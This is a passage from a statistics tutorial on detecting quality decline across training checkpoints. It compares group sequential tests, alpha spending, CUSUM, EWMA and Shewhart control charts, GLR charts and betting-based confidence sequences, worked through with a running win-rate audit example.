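When the number of looks is fixed in advance, a moderately higher threshold is enough. Statisticians developed such group sequential designs for clinical trials, where a committee periodically tests all the data so far. Suppose the auditor plans five looks at the pooled labels, after checkpoints 8, 16, 24, 32 and 40, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm over the whole run. Three standard rules give these limits, in standard errors:

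| Look | Checkpoint | Bonferroni | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2.58 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 16 | 2.58 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 24 | 2.58 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 32 | 2.58 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 40 | 2.58 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

For five looks and a 5% total risk of a false alarm, Bonferroni allows a 1% risk at each look. This is valid however the looks are related, but it is stricter than necessary when they share labels. Pocock's rule also uses the same limit at every look, but it accounts for the overlap and so allows 1.58%. The relative difference grows with the number of looks. For 20 looks, Bonferroni allows 0.25% each and Pocock 0.75%. With five looks, the O'Brien–Fleming limit at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k), which falls from 4.56 at the first look to 2.04 at the last, close to the ordinary 1.96. For both Pocock's rule and O'Brien–Fleming, statisticians calculate the chance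 of a first false alarm at each look and adjust the limits until these chances add up to 5%.

The rules differ most at the start. If the true win rate were 0.55 from the first checkpoint, the pooled result at checkpoint 8 would average 2.9 standard errors below 0.60. The chance of an alarm at that look would be about 68% with Pocock's rule, 62% with Bonferroni and 5% with O'Brien–Fleming.

Pocock's rule has a higher limit at the last look than the O'Brien–Fleming rule. In *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, Pocock (1978) applies his rule to a lymphoma trial with five looks at the data. At the last look, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one drug combination and 23 of 67 to the other, a difference of 2.06 standard errors. This would have been significant in a single test and would have narrowly passed the O'Brien–Fleming limit of 2.04, but it fell short of Pocock's 2.41.

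Designers can make up for the lost power by collecting more data. To keep 90% power with five looks, Pocock's rule needs up to 21% more data than a single test, but if the effect is real, it uses 31% less on average because trials often stop early. Going from five looks to 20 reduces the average by only another 3%. The textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* compares Pocock's rule with O'Brien–Fleming for three looks at the same power. Pocock's rule stops 39% of trials at the first look, compared with 6% for O'Brien–Fleming, but its maximum sample is 15% larger than a single test's, while O'Brien–Fleming's is 2% larger.

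These comparisons assume that the effect is present from the beginning, as it usually is in a drug trial. They also provide little information about the size of the effect. A test is most likely to cross an early limit when chance exaggerates the difference. In one simulation from the same chapter, the average estimated effect among trials that reached significance was 0.53, when the true effect was 0.35. The audited win rate at the time of an alarm is therefore likely to overstate the decline.

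### Spending the error budget over time

These limits assume equally spaced looks, which real schedules rarely provide. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, a large trial of a heart drug, planned seven looks with O'Brien–Fleming limits. It stopped almost a year early, at the sixth look, when the result was 2.82 standard errors and the limit was 2.23. But the committee had met on calendar dates, so the amount of new data varied between meetings, and its members might have wanted an extra meeting. These difficulties led Lan and DeMets to develop alpha spending.

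Alpha is the total permitted risk of a false alarm, here 5%. The auditor chooses in advance how much of it the tests may use by the time a fraction t of the planned labels has arrived. Two common choices approximate the earlier rules:

Pocock type: α(t) = 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

O'Brien–Fleming type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√t)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. After 60% of the labels, the Pocock type has used 3.5 of the five percentage points and the O'Brien–Fleming type 1.1. At each look, software calculates the limit that uses exactly the amount released since the previous one. The auditor need not fix the number or timing of the looks.

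### Why these designs fit training runs imperfectly

Alpha spending still requires the planned total, because t is a fraction of it. If developers end a run early, at checkpoint 24 of 40, an O'Brien–Fleming schedule leaves most of its permitted risk unused, so the tests were stricter than necessary. If they extend a run after the final look, no permitted risk remains for further tests. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) demonstrated this limit in 10,000 simulated experiments with no true difference. Alpha spending held the false-alarm rate at exactly 5% at the planned end but could not continue beyond it. The rate for an ordinary test repeated at intervals approached 100%.

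Extending a study is easier to handle before the last look. *Sequential Analysis* works through a study that grew from 198 observations to 206, which lowered the significance level allowed at the final look from 0.0216 to 0.0208. If a run has no planned end, the auditor needs a method that doesn't require one, such as a confidence sequence.

Alpha spending permits unscheduled looks, but *Sequential Analysis* warns that the decision to look must not depend on the data already collected. An auditor who orders another audit because of a poor result at checkpoint 19 violates this condition. The harm is probably small, since DeMets and Lan report that with the usual spending functions, more than doubling the frequency of looks after a strong trend has very little effect on the overall risk of a false alarm. A deliberate attempt to exploit the method could double that risk from 5% to 10%.

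The most serious problem is that drift usually begins partway through a run. The pooled mean then includes many labels from before the onset, which dilute the decline. At checkpoint 30 of the running example, the true win rate is 0.50 but the pooled win rate averages 0.58. With h healthy audits before the onset and m audits since, pooling everything multiplies the expected result from the later labels alone by

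√(m/(h + m)).

Ten checkpoints into the decline, the factor is √(10/30) = 0.58, which reduces the expected result from 3.6 standard errors to 2.0. If the same decline had followed 200 healthy checkpoints instead of 20, the expected result would be only 0.8 standard errors, so this test takes longer to detect a change after a longer healthy record.

The five-look design therefore reacts late. At checkpoint 24, four checkpoints into the decline, each rule has only about a 1–2% chance of giving an alarm. At checkpoint 32, the chance rises to 59% with Bonferroni, 66% with Pocock's rule and 70% with O'Brien–Fleming. All three are almost certain to detect the decline at checkpoint 40, but by then the win rate is 0.40. O'Brien–Fleming does best here because its later limits are lower.

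The dilution can cause the auditor to miss a smaller change entirely. A lasting fall of 0.03 starting at checkpoint 21, the size of the rare failure described earlier, would average 2.7 standard errors if only the last 20 audits were pooled. Pooling all 40 reduces this to 1.9. The chance of a significant result at the last look is then 46% with O'Brien–Fleming and 32% with Pocock's rule.

Discarding the early labels would help if the auditor knew when the decline began. Trying every possible starting point and keeping the most alarming result is also repeated testing, so it needs its own stricter limits.

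### Watching many metrics or prompt categories

False alarms also become more common when an auditor tracks several metrics. If graders score accuracy, helpfulness, tone, safety and format at each of 40 checkpoints, testing all 200 results at the 5% level would produce ten false alarms on average in a healthy run. A Bonferroni correction for all 200 tests runs each one at the 0.025% level, which raises the alarm limit from 3.23 standard errors for one metric to 3.66. This is somewhat stricter than necessary if the scores are correlated, as they often will be when graders score the same outputs on every metric.

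Pocock advises giving one outcome priority in trials that measure several, and using the others as an informal check. In an audit, the overall win rate could trigger the alarm, and the individual metrics could help explain it. But this would miss a failure that barely affects the overall rate.

Another option is to tolerate some false alarms and control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. The familywise error rate is instead the chance of at least one false alarm among all the tests. Johari and colleagues show how to control the false discovery rate across many sequential tests. This is a reasonable target if an alarm only leads to a closer look at one category, but it offers less protection than familywise control if any single alarm stops training. In a completely healthy run, the two rates are equal because every alarm is false.

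Dividing the prompts into categories can still be worthwhile. Suppose each audit's 100 labels cover 20 equally common categories, five labels each. If the rare failure described earlier fell entirely within one category, all five labels there would be losses. But a healthy category with a win rate of 0.60 also loses all five about 1% of the time, so raising an alarm at five losses would cause about eight false alarms over 20 categories and 40 checkpoints.

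Requiring ten straight losses across two consecutive audits reduces the expected number of false alarms to 0.08 for the whole run, and the auditor would still detect the complete failure at the second audit after it began. The rule works this well only if the failure is complete and falls within one of the chosen categories. If the win rate in that category fell to 0.30 instead of zero, a pair of consecutive audits would produce ten straight losses only about 3% of the time.

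## How do control charts and CUSUM detect a drift?

Group sequential designs are slow to detect a late decline because they pool it with all the healthy audits before it. Control charts avoid this by giving older audits less weight, or none. Factories have used them for about a century to detect when a machine drifts out of adjustment. Their problem is much the same as in an audit series, since the change can come at any time and the inspector wants to catch it quickly without stopping production unnecessarily. Statisticians call this problem sequential or quickest change detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys the main methods.

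### Three charts on one series

Each chart needs the healthy mean μ₀ and the standard error of one audit, s = σ/√n. In the running example, μ₀ is 60 wins per 100 labels and s is 4.9 wins. The audited result at checkpoint t is xₜ, and the charts test only for falls.

Shewhart's chart is the oldest and uses only the latest audit. It gives an alarm when

xₜ < μ₀ − L·s.

L is the only constant to choose. Factories usually set it to 3 and watch for changes in both directions. For a chart that detects only falls, L = 3.07 puts the limit at 45.0 wins.

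The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) combines each new audit with the previous average:

yₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)yₜ₋₁, starting from y₀ = μ₀.

The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, an audit from five checkpoints ago counts about a third as much as the newest one. With λ = 1, the chart becomes Shewhart's. The alarm limit is

μ₀ − L·s·√( λ/(2 − λ) · [1 − (1 − λ)²ᵗ] ).

The term in square brackets is close to 1 after about ten audits, so the limit settles at 55.2 wins with λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938.

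Page's CUSUM (1954), short for cumulative sum, adds up shortfalls:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (μ₀ − xₜ) − k), starting from S₀ = 0.

CUSUM subtracts the allowance k at every audit, so the sum Sₜ tends to return to zero when there is no drift. It raises an alarm when Sₜ reaches the threshold h. A common choice is k = 0.5s and h = 5s, which here means 2.45 and 24.5 wins.

Suppose the EWMA stands at 60 and the CUSUM at zero after checkpoint 20, and the next nine audits give the results below:

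| Checkpoint | True win rate | Wins in audit | EWMA | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.59 | 62 | 60.4 | 0 |
| 22 | 0.58 | 53 | 58.9 | 4.55 |
| 23 | 0.57 | 61 | 59.3 | 1.10 |
| 24 | 0.56 | 51 | 57.7 | 7.65 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 58 | 57.7 | 7.20 |
| 26 | 0.54 | 56 | 57.4 | 8.75 |
| 27 | 0.53 | 48 | 55.5 | 18.30 |
| 28 | 0.52 | 55 | 55.4 | 20.85 |
| 29 | 0.51 | 50 | 54.3 | 28.40 |

At checkpoint 22, the EWMA is 0.2 × 53 + 0.8 × 60.4 = 58.9, and the CUSUM is 0 + (60 − 53) − 2.45 = 4.55. At checkpoint 23 the audit has 61 wins, so the CUSUM changes by (60 − 61) − 2.45 = −3.45 and drops to 1.10. The EWMA and CUSUM charts both give an alarm at checkpoint 29, a delay of eight checkpoints. The Shewhart chart gives no alarm because even the worst audit, with 48 wins, stays above its limit.

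The CUSUM can also be used to estimate when the decline began. It was last at zero at checkpoint 21, so the estimate is checkpoint 22, which is one checkpoint too late. The eight audits since then average 54 wins. That average overstates the current win rate of 0.51 because quality was still falling during those audits.

### Where the CUSUM formula comes from

The CUSUM formula follows from comparing two explanations of each audit. In one, the result comes from a normal distribution with mean μ₀. In the other, the mean has already fallen to μ₀ − Δ. Both distributions have standard deviation s. The log-likelihood ratio is the logarithm of how much more probable the result is under the second explanation than under the first:

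ℓ(xₜ) = [(xₜ − μ₀)² − (xₜ − μ₀ + Δ)²] / (2s²) = (Δ/s²) · [(μ₀ − xₜ) − Δ/2].

In a healthy run, ℓ averages −Δ²/(2s²), so its running total tends to decrease. After a fall of Δ, ℓ averages +Δ²/(2s²) and the total tends to increase. The total is therefore likely to reach its lowest point near the onset of the fall. Page's procedure measures how far the total has risen above its lowest point so far, which is the same as resetting the sum to zero whenever it would become negative. Dividing by the constant Δ/s² gives the formula for Sₜ, with k = Δ/2.

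The allowance should be half the fall the auditor most wants to detect. An allowance of 0.5s targets a fall of one standard error, or 4.9 percentage points in the example. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives 0.5s as the usual default and notes that a small allowance suits small shifts but makes the chart slow to react to large ones.

Restarting at zero also keeps a long healthy record from offsetting evidence of drift in later audits. The CUSUM is near zero after 200 healthy audits, just as it is after 20.

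### Average run length and the risk in one run

Raising the alarm threshold h makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. Designers usually describe how rare false alarms are by the average run length γ, the mean number of audits until a false alarm when nothing has changed. The false-alarm rate is 1/γ.

A developer with one run of 40 checkpoints cares more about the chance of any false alarm in that run. False alarms from these charts arrive at a nearly constant rate, so the chance of at least one in m healthy audits is approximately

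1 − e^(−m/γ).

For 40 audits, γ = 800 gives a false-alarm risk of 4.9%, while the conventional two-sided Shewhart chart, with γ = 370, gives about 10%. Even when γ is large, about 63% of healthy series have a false alarm before they reach γ audits. The risk also adds up across projects, so ten healthy runs of 40 audits each, with γ = 930, have a 35% chance of at least one false alarm.

Published tables give γ for common designs. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from a quality control textbook, lists a γ of 465 for a CUSUM with k = 0.5s and h = 5s that signals on both rises and falls. Signaling only on falls halves the number of false alarms, so γ is about 930 and the risk of a false alarm over 40 audits is about 4%. The EWMA constants used above also give a two-sided γ of 465, and a one-sided Shewhart chart with L = 3.07 has a γ of about 930.

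Siegmund's approximation gives the average run length of a one-sided CUSUM for any design. With k, h and the actual fall d all in standard errors,

average run length ≈ (e^(2ab) − 2ab − 1) / (2a²), where a = k − d and b = h + 1.166.

With d = 0 this equals γ. For the standard design it gives 938, close to the 930 implied by the table. Knoth's *Statistical Process Control* (2024), a free R package, computes run lengths for CUSUM, EWMA and related charts more exactly, including when the mean drifts.

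### Small and large falls

After a real change, the average run length should be short. The same textbook chapter gives these values for a sudden shift that lasts. The second column converts the shift into the win rate of the running example:

| Shift, in standard errors | Fall in win rate | Shewhart | EWMA | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 0.024 | 155 | 40 | 38 |
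| 1 | 0.049 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 0.098 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The run length counts the audit that raises the alarm, so the delay T after a shift is one less than the number shown. For a fall of one standard error, CUSUM and EWMA need about a quarter as many audits as Shewhart's chart, even though they give fewer false alarms. Shewhart's chart is faster only for falls of about three standard errors or more. Xie and colleagues cite a proof that Shewhart's chart has the best chance of catching a change at the first audit where it appears. This makes the chart useful for detecting a shortcut that spreads between two checkpoints and ruins many outputs.

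Many factories run a CUSUM and a Shewhart chart together to cover both cases. An auditor who does this should widen the limits on both charts, because each chart adds its own false alarms. An EWMA with a larger λ is a compromise between the two charts. With λ = 0.4, it takes an average of 12.7 audits to detect a shift of one standard error and 1.95 to detect a shift of three.

Changing the allowance cannot make a small effect easy to detect. The rare failure described earlier lowers the overall win rate by 0.03, or 0.61 standard errors. By Siegmund's approximation, the standard CUSUM needs about 25 audits to detect this shift, and a CUSUM tuned to exactly this shift, with the same γ, needs about 22, but only 20 audits remain after the onset.

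Lucas and Crosier proposed a simpler adjustment in 1982, which is to start the CUSUM at h/2 instead of zero. This head start helps when a problem may be present from the first audit, for instance after developers change the reward and restart training. For a shift of one standard error, it shortens the average run length from 10.4 audits to 6.35, while the two-sided γ drops only from 465 to 430. It does little for a decline that starts at checkpoint 21, because without earlier drift the sum will usually have returned to zero by then.

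### How fast can any detector be?

In 1971, Gary Lorden set out a way to compare all possible detectors. Any rule must have an average run length of at least γ, and its score is its expected delay in the worst case. If N is the audit at which the rule gives an alarm, and τ the onset, the score is the largest possible value of

E[ max(0, N − τ) | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ with t = τ ],

over every onset and every set of audit results before it. For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves the sum at zero when the change comes, so the average run lengths in the table, which start from zero, already describe the worst case. A gentler criterion by Moshe Pollak averages over the histories that produced no false alarm.

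Lorden showed that for large γ, no rule can have a worst-case delay much shorter than

log γ / I,

where I is the expected log-likelihood ratio per audit after the change. This I is also a KL divergence, but between the healthy and the degraded distributions of audit results, and it has nothing to do with how far the model has moved from its starting point. For normal audits, I = Δ²/(2s²) = nΔ²/(2σ²), so it grows in proportion to the number of labels. CUSUM attains the bound to first order, which means that the ratio of its delay to the bound approaches 1 as γ grows.

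The bound is only a rough guide at the values of γ an auditor would use. For a fall of one standard error, I is 0.5, and with γ = 930 the formula gives 6.8/0.5 = 13.7 audits. CUSUM's actual delay is shorter, at 9.4 audits, because the formula leaves out terms that stay about the same size however large γ becomes. Here those terms amount to about four audits. The formula is more reliable for showing how delay depends on the design. Doubling the number of labels per audit roughly halves the number of audits needed. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds (log 10)/I audits, or 4.6 in this case.

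In 1986, George Moustakides proved the stronger result that a slightly modified CUSUM minimises Lorden's worst-case delay exactly, for every γ. This holds only if the auditor knows the distribution of audit results before and after the change, the audits are independent, and the change is abrupt and lasting. The result no longer applies if the real fall differs from the one to which k is tuned.

The main alternative is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. CUSUM evaluates the single most likely onset, while Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the evidence for every possible onset:

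Rₜ = (1 + Rₜ₋₁) · e^ℓ(xₜ), starting from R₀ = 0.

In a healthy run, e^ℓ averages exactly 1, so R rises by an average of one per audit, and its expected value at the alarm equals γ, the expected number of audits up to that point. An alarm threshold of 930 therefore guarantees that γ is at least 930. In the series above, R starts from zero at checkpoint 20 and reaches about 230 at checkpoint 28 and 1,070 at checkpoint 29, so the alarm comes at checkpoint 29, as it does with the other two charts.

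The choice between these procedures matters little here. When false alarms are very rare, CUSUM is faster at detecting a change present from the start, and Shiryaev–Roberts is faster at detecting one that comes late. *Optimal Design of the Shiryaev–Roberts Chart* (Polunchenko, 2016) found numerically that a well-chosen head start makes Shiryaev–Roberts nearly the fastest procedure no matter when the change occurs, with the largest gains for faint changes. *Comparison of EWMA, CUSUM and Shiryayev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting a Shift* (Srivastava and Wu) concluded that EWMA is less efficient than the other two when γ is large. At the moderate γ in the table above, EWMA is about as fast as CUSUM.

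### When the baseline comes from a few audits

So far we have assumed that the auditor knows the healthy win rate is 0.60. In practice, the auditor estimates it from early audits, with some sampling error. An average over five audits has a standard error of 4.9/√5 = 2.2 percentage points. If the estimate is one standard error too high, healthy audits will appear to fall short by 2.2 points on average, which uses up nearly all of the 2.45-point allowance.

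For the CUSUM, Siegmund's approximation then puts γ at about 48 instead of 930, so roughly half of healthy 40-checkpoint runs would have a false alarm. With a baseline from 20 audits, an estimate one standard error too high still reduces γ to about 170. For Shewhart's chart, γ is about 230 in the first case and 450 with 20 audits. An estimate that is too low makes false alarms rarer but slows detection.

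*Head to Head Comparative Study of Control Charts* finds the opposite, that errors in the estimated parameters harm Shewhart's chart more than CUSUM and EWMA. It also finds that CUSUM and EWMA no longer perform alike once their parameters are estimated. The conclusions may differ because different parameters are uncertain. With win/loss labels, the standard deviation follows from the win rate, so the main uncertainty is in the mean. CUSUM is designed to accumulate small, lasting differences from the assumed mean, so it also accumulates the error from a wrong baseline.

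One remedy is to state the baseline as a range. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) does this with the scores of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. It defines the team's weak period as any average margin of −1 point per game or worse, and looks for an improvement to better than +1. The method also doesn't assume a particular distribution of scores. An auditor can apply the same idea to the CUSUM by setting μ₀ at 0.58, the lowest win rate that still counts as healthy. If the true healthy rate is above 0.58, false alarms only become rarer. In the running example, the win rate reaches 0.58 at checkpoint 22, so this margin delays the alarm by about two checkpoints.

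If later audits reuse one set of prompts but the baseline came from others, the CUSUM will also accumulate the difference in difficulty.

### When a healthy run improves

A fixed baseline has a more basic problem in training, since quality should rise. In the slow curve from earlier, the win rate starts at 0.50, peaks at 0.60 at checkpoint 20 and then declines. If the baseline is 0.50, the true win rate doesn't fall below it until checkpoint 54. The chart would detect only that the model had become worse than it was at the start, long after training had begun to do harm.

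Charting later results against a straight line fitted to the early audits is unreliable, because small audits determine a slope poorly. With ten audits of 100 labels, the standard error of the slope is 0.54 percentage points per checkpoint, more than half the drift rate in the running example. By checkpoint 30, the extrapolated line would be uncertain by about 13 points. With 20 audits, that uncertainty would fall to about four points, still nearly one standard error of a single audit. A straight line might also be the wrong shape, because healthy progress tends to slow down.

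Charting the gap between proxy and gold uses more information. The auditor fits the early gold scores to the proxy scores and then applies the CUSUM to

eₜ = (a + b·rₜ) − xₜ,

where rₜ is the mean proxy score at checkpoint t, and a and b come from the fit. If training speeds up or stalls, the expected gold score changes with the proxy.

For the gap, the coefficient b is as hard to estimate as the slope over time, and extrapolating to much higher proxy scores is just as uncertain. The gap on Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve also widens at an increasing rate, so a CUSUM with a straight-line baseline may give an alarm while the model is still improving. Such an alarm correctly indicates that each extra point of proxy score now brings less real quality, but it doesn't show that training should have stopped.

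The auditor can also predict each audit result from an expected curve and chart the residuals, the differences between predicted and actual results. The expected curve can come from earlier healthy runs with the same recipe. Without such runs, the auditor could forecast each result from the ones just before it. Statisticians often do this when neighbouring observations are correlated, because a good forecast leaves nearly independent residuals.

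However, a forecast based on recent audits falls along with the scores, which makes a decline harder to detect. Suppose the forecast is an EWMA with λ = 0.2. After a sudden fall of ten points, the residual averages 10 points at first, then 8, then 6.4, and keeps shrinking. During a steady decline of δ points per checkpoint, the forecast's average lag behind the true mean grows to δ/λ, so a decline of one point per checkpoint produces an average residual of at most five points. If the forecast also followed the recent slope, that residual would be almost zero.

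Han and Tsung (2005) used simulations in *Comparison of the Cuscore, GLRT and CUSUM Control Charts* to measure how much this fading delays detection. They set γ at about 870 and used a CUSUM tuned to a shift of one standard deviation. The CUSUM took 7.8 observations on average to detect a change that began at one standard deviation and grew to 1.25, but 128 to detect one that began at the same size and faded to 0.25. The expected curve should therefore come from other runs, or from audits that predate any suspected decline.

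### When the change is a ramp

Lorden's bound and Moustakides's theorem assume an abrupt change, but the decline in the running example is gradual. CUSUM still works well on it. Its average delay, calculated by following the chart's probabilities from one audit to the next, is about 7.5 checkpoints, compared with 10.2 for Shewhart's chart at the same γ of 930. The chance of an alarm by checkpoint 30 is 85% with CUSUM and 39% with Shewhart's chart. EWMA does about as well as CUSUM.

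By checkpoint 32, CUSUM has raised an alarm in about 98% of runs, compared with 70% for the five-look O'Brien–Fleming design, which tests the pooled labels and has a similar risk of false alarms. A small part of the difference arises because CUSUM tests for changes in only one direction, and the rest because it leaves out most of the healthy audits and tests at every checkpoint.

CUSUM can still miss a very gentle decline. On the slow curve, the fall from the peak would stay below the allowance of 0.0245 until about checkpoint 36, so the average increment of the sum would be negative until then, as in a healthy run.

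A generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) chart doesn't require the size of the change in advance. At each audit, it tries every possible onset and uses the size of decline that fits best. For a ramp that starts at τ, later audits get more weight, because the fall should be larger there. The statistic is the largest value over τ of

Σ wᵢ(μ₀ − xᵢ) / (s·√Σ wᵢ²), with wᵢ = i − τ + 1,

where both sums run from the audit at τ to the latest one. Setting every wᵢ to 1 gives the version for a sudden shift.

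For the nine audits in the series above, the ramp version puts the onset at checkpoint 21 and the drift rate at 1.03 percentage points per checkpoint. The true values are 21 and 1. The sudden-shift version puts the onset at checkpoint 24. This is only one invented series, but the dissertation *The Design of GLR Control Charts for Process Monitoring* found the same pattern more generally. When the true change was linear, the ramp version detected it sooner than the sudden-shift version over a wide range of drift rates, and dated the onset more accurately. Choi and Lee (2014) developed a GLR chart that monitors for a sustained shift and a linear drift at the same time.

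Knowing the shape of the decline has limited benefit. Ten audits into the decline, with the onset known, ramp weights give an expected result of 4.0 standard errors, while equal weights give 3.6. Even for a very long ramp, the advantage cannot exceed about 15%, which equal weights could match with a third more labels.

Searching over onsets and sizes also requires a stricter limit, which was 3.675 standard errors for Han and Tsung's GLR charts at γ ≈ 870. In the series above, the GLR statistic is about 3.5 at checkpoint 29 for either version, so with a limit near 3.675 the alarm would come later than with CUSUM.

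Han and Tsung prove that for very large γ, their GLR chart detects every change faster than CUSUM does, except a change whose final size is the one the CUSUM was tuned for. In their simulations, γ was too small for this result to hold in every case. CUSUM took 24 observations to detect a change that settled at 0.625 standard deviations, while the GLR charts took 29 to 30. At 1.25 standard deviations, CUSUM took 7.8 observations and the GLR charts took over 9. The GLR charts were clearly faster only for very large changes. At five standard deviations, they took 1.4 observations and CUSUM took 2.0.

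An auditor who accepts a 5% risk over 40 checkpoints has almost the same γ as those simulations. A CUSUM is therefore a sensible default if earlier runs suggest a plausible size for the decline and the chart is tuned to it. Knoth argues that GLR charts deserve more routine use, and the case for them is stronger when the auditor doesn't know how large the decline might be or needs to estimate when it began.

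## How can an auditor look after every label and still limit false alarms?

With anytime-valid methods, an auditor can check after every label, stop or continue for any reason, and still keep the risk of a false alarm within a fixed limit. These methods don't need a planned number of labels, as alpha spending does, or an assumed distribution of audit results, which the run length of a CUSUM depends on. They treat evidence as a gambler's winnings in a fair game.

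### Testing by betting

Suppose the auditor in the running example wants to test whether the true win rate is still at least m = 0.60. An imaginary gambler who doubts it starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on losses. Each label x is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and it multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ(m − x).

Here λ is the size of the bet, not the EWMA constant. With λ = 0.2, a loss multiplies wealth by 1.12 and a win by 0.92. If the true win rate is 0.60, the average factor is 0.6 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 1.12 = 1, so the game is fair. If the win rate is higher, the gambler loses money on average. A large gain in wealth is therefore evidence that the win rate has fallen below 0.60.

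Five labels might change the gambler's wealth like this:

| | Start | Loss | Loss | Win | Loss | Win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 1 | 1.12 | 1.25 | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.19 |

A whole audit of 100 labels multiplies wealth by 0.63 if it contains 60 wins and by 4.5 if it contains 50.

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if the hypothesis is true, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To keep the risk of a false alarm to at most 5%, the auditor raises the alarm when wealth reaches 20. If the gambler stops on reaching 20, the expected final wealth is at most 1, because no stopping rule makes a fair game profitable. The cases that reach 20 contribute at least 20 times their probability to that expectation, and the other cases cannot contribute less than zero. The probability of reaching 20 is therefore at most 1/20, however many times the auditor looks.

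The gambler must choose λ before seeing the label. Otherwise, the gambler could bet nothing whenever the label is a win and the maximum whenever it is a loss. Each loss would multiply wealth by 2.5, and four losses would trigger an alarm, usually within about ten labels, even in a healthy run. But λ can depend on earlier labels, so the gambler can bet more as evidence of a decline accumulates.

Wealth must also stay non-negative, which requires λ ≤ 1/(1 − m), or 2.5 in this example. With a larger λ, a win would leave the gambler in debt. The last step of Ville's proof would then fail because debts would offset winnings, and a gambler with unlimited credit can nearly always get ahead eventually by raising the stakes after each setback. If λ is exactly 2.5, a single win reduces wealth to zero, and no later evidence can restore it. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and require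 bets that avoid it.

The gambler's wealth is an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most one at any stopping time if the hypothesis is true. The labels don't have to be independent or follow a known distribution, as long as each lies between 0 and 1 and has an expected value of at least m given all the earlier labels. Drawing a new random prompt for each label meets this condition in a healthy run, but reusing a set of prompts that happens to be unusually hard does not.

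For win/loss labels, the factors 0.92 and 1.12 are the likelihood ratios between a win rate of 0.552 and one of 0.60, so the logarithm of wealth is the same kind of running sum that CUSUM uses, without the resets. The best bet depends on how far quality has fallen. If the win rate were 0.50 from the first label, wealth would grow fastest with λ = 0.42 and reach 20 after about 150 labels, compared with about 200 for λ = 0.2. A single conventional one-sided test also needs about 150 labels to detect this fall with 80% probability.

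An auditor who doesn't know the size of the fall can divide the initial wealth among several gamblers who use different values of λ, then track their total wealth. This is valid because an average of e-processes is also an e-process, even when they all use the same labels.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence gives the same protection to an estimate. It is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, … that satisfies

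P(the true value lies in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − α.

A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after every label, with at least a 95% chance that all of these intervals contain the true value, whereas an ordinary 95% interval has that chance only at one sample size chosen in advance.

Darling and Robbins introduced confidence sequences in 1967, but Ramdas and colleagues report that they remained a niche subject until about 2017. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, extended them to data whose distribution is unknown. One of their boundaries, the normal mixture, is simple enough to calculate by hand. For n labels between 0 and 1, the interval extends on either side of the audited mean by

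(1/n) · √( (v + ρ) · log((v + ρ)/(α²ρ)) ), with v = n/4.

The 1/4 is the largest variance such a label can have. The constant ρ, which the auditor must fix in advance, determines the sample size at which the interval is tightest relative to an ordinary one. For α = 0.05, ρ should be v/8.2 at the chosen sample size, or about 3 for 100 labels and 30 for 1,000.

The table compares this boundary with an ordinary 95% interval for win/loss labels with σ = 0.5, in percentage points:

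| Labels so far | Ordinary interval | Sequence tuned to 100 labels | Sequence tuned to 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 | ±15.2 | ±19.1 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±5.1 | ±4.8 |
| 4,000 | ±1.5 | ±2.7 | ±2.5 |

The confidence sequence allows unlimited looks, but near the sample size it is tuned for, it is about 1.55 times as wide as the ordinary interval. Matching the ordinary interval's precision would take roughly two and a half times as many labels. Its limit there is about 3.03 standard errors, which is lower than the 3.23 that a Bonferroni correction requires for just 40 looks.

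Howard and colleagues calculate that the limit rises only from about 3.0 to 3.6 standard errors when the sample is 100 times the size the auditor tuned for. They recommend tuning for a fairly small sample because the interval widens faster below the chosen size than above it.

Other boundaries eventually become narrower than the normal mixture because they grow with √(log log n), the rate required by the law of the iterated logarithm. But the normal mixture is narrower over about three orders of magnitude in sample size, which covers most practical cases.

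The formula assumes the largest possible variance, which wastes labels when scores vary little. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, avoid this by running a separate game for every possible value of the mean, in which a gambler bets against that value. The confidence set contains the values for which the gambler's wealth has stayed below 1/α. The gambler betting against the true mean reaches 1/α with probability at most α, so the set excludes the true mean with at most that probability. In their example with low-variance, asymmetric data, these intervals were narrower than those from the other methods they compared.

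The asymptotic confidence sequences of *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) also adapt to the observed variance, and they apply to a much wider range of estimates. But their guarantee is approximate and becomes accurate only as the sample grows, which is a drawback for an auditor who wants to start testing after a hundred labels.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, tested the betting approach on simulated win/loss data with a success rate of 0.6, as in the running example. They generated 1,000 series of 1,000 labels and allowed a 10% risk of ever excluding the true rate. Under continuous monitoring, the ordinary lower confidence bound soon exceeded that risk, while the betting bound stayed within it. The betting bound was also tighter than an ordinary bound checked every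 25 labels, with the permitted risk divided among the checks.

### Why a late decline is hard to detect

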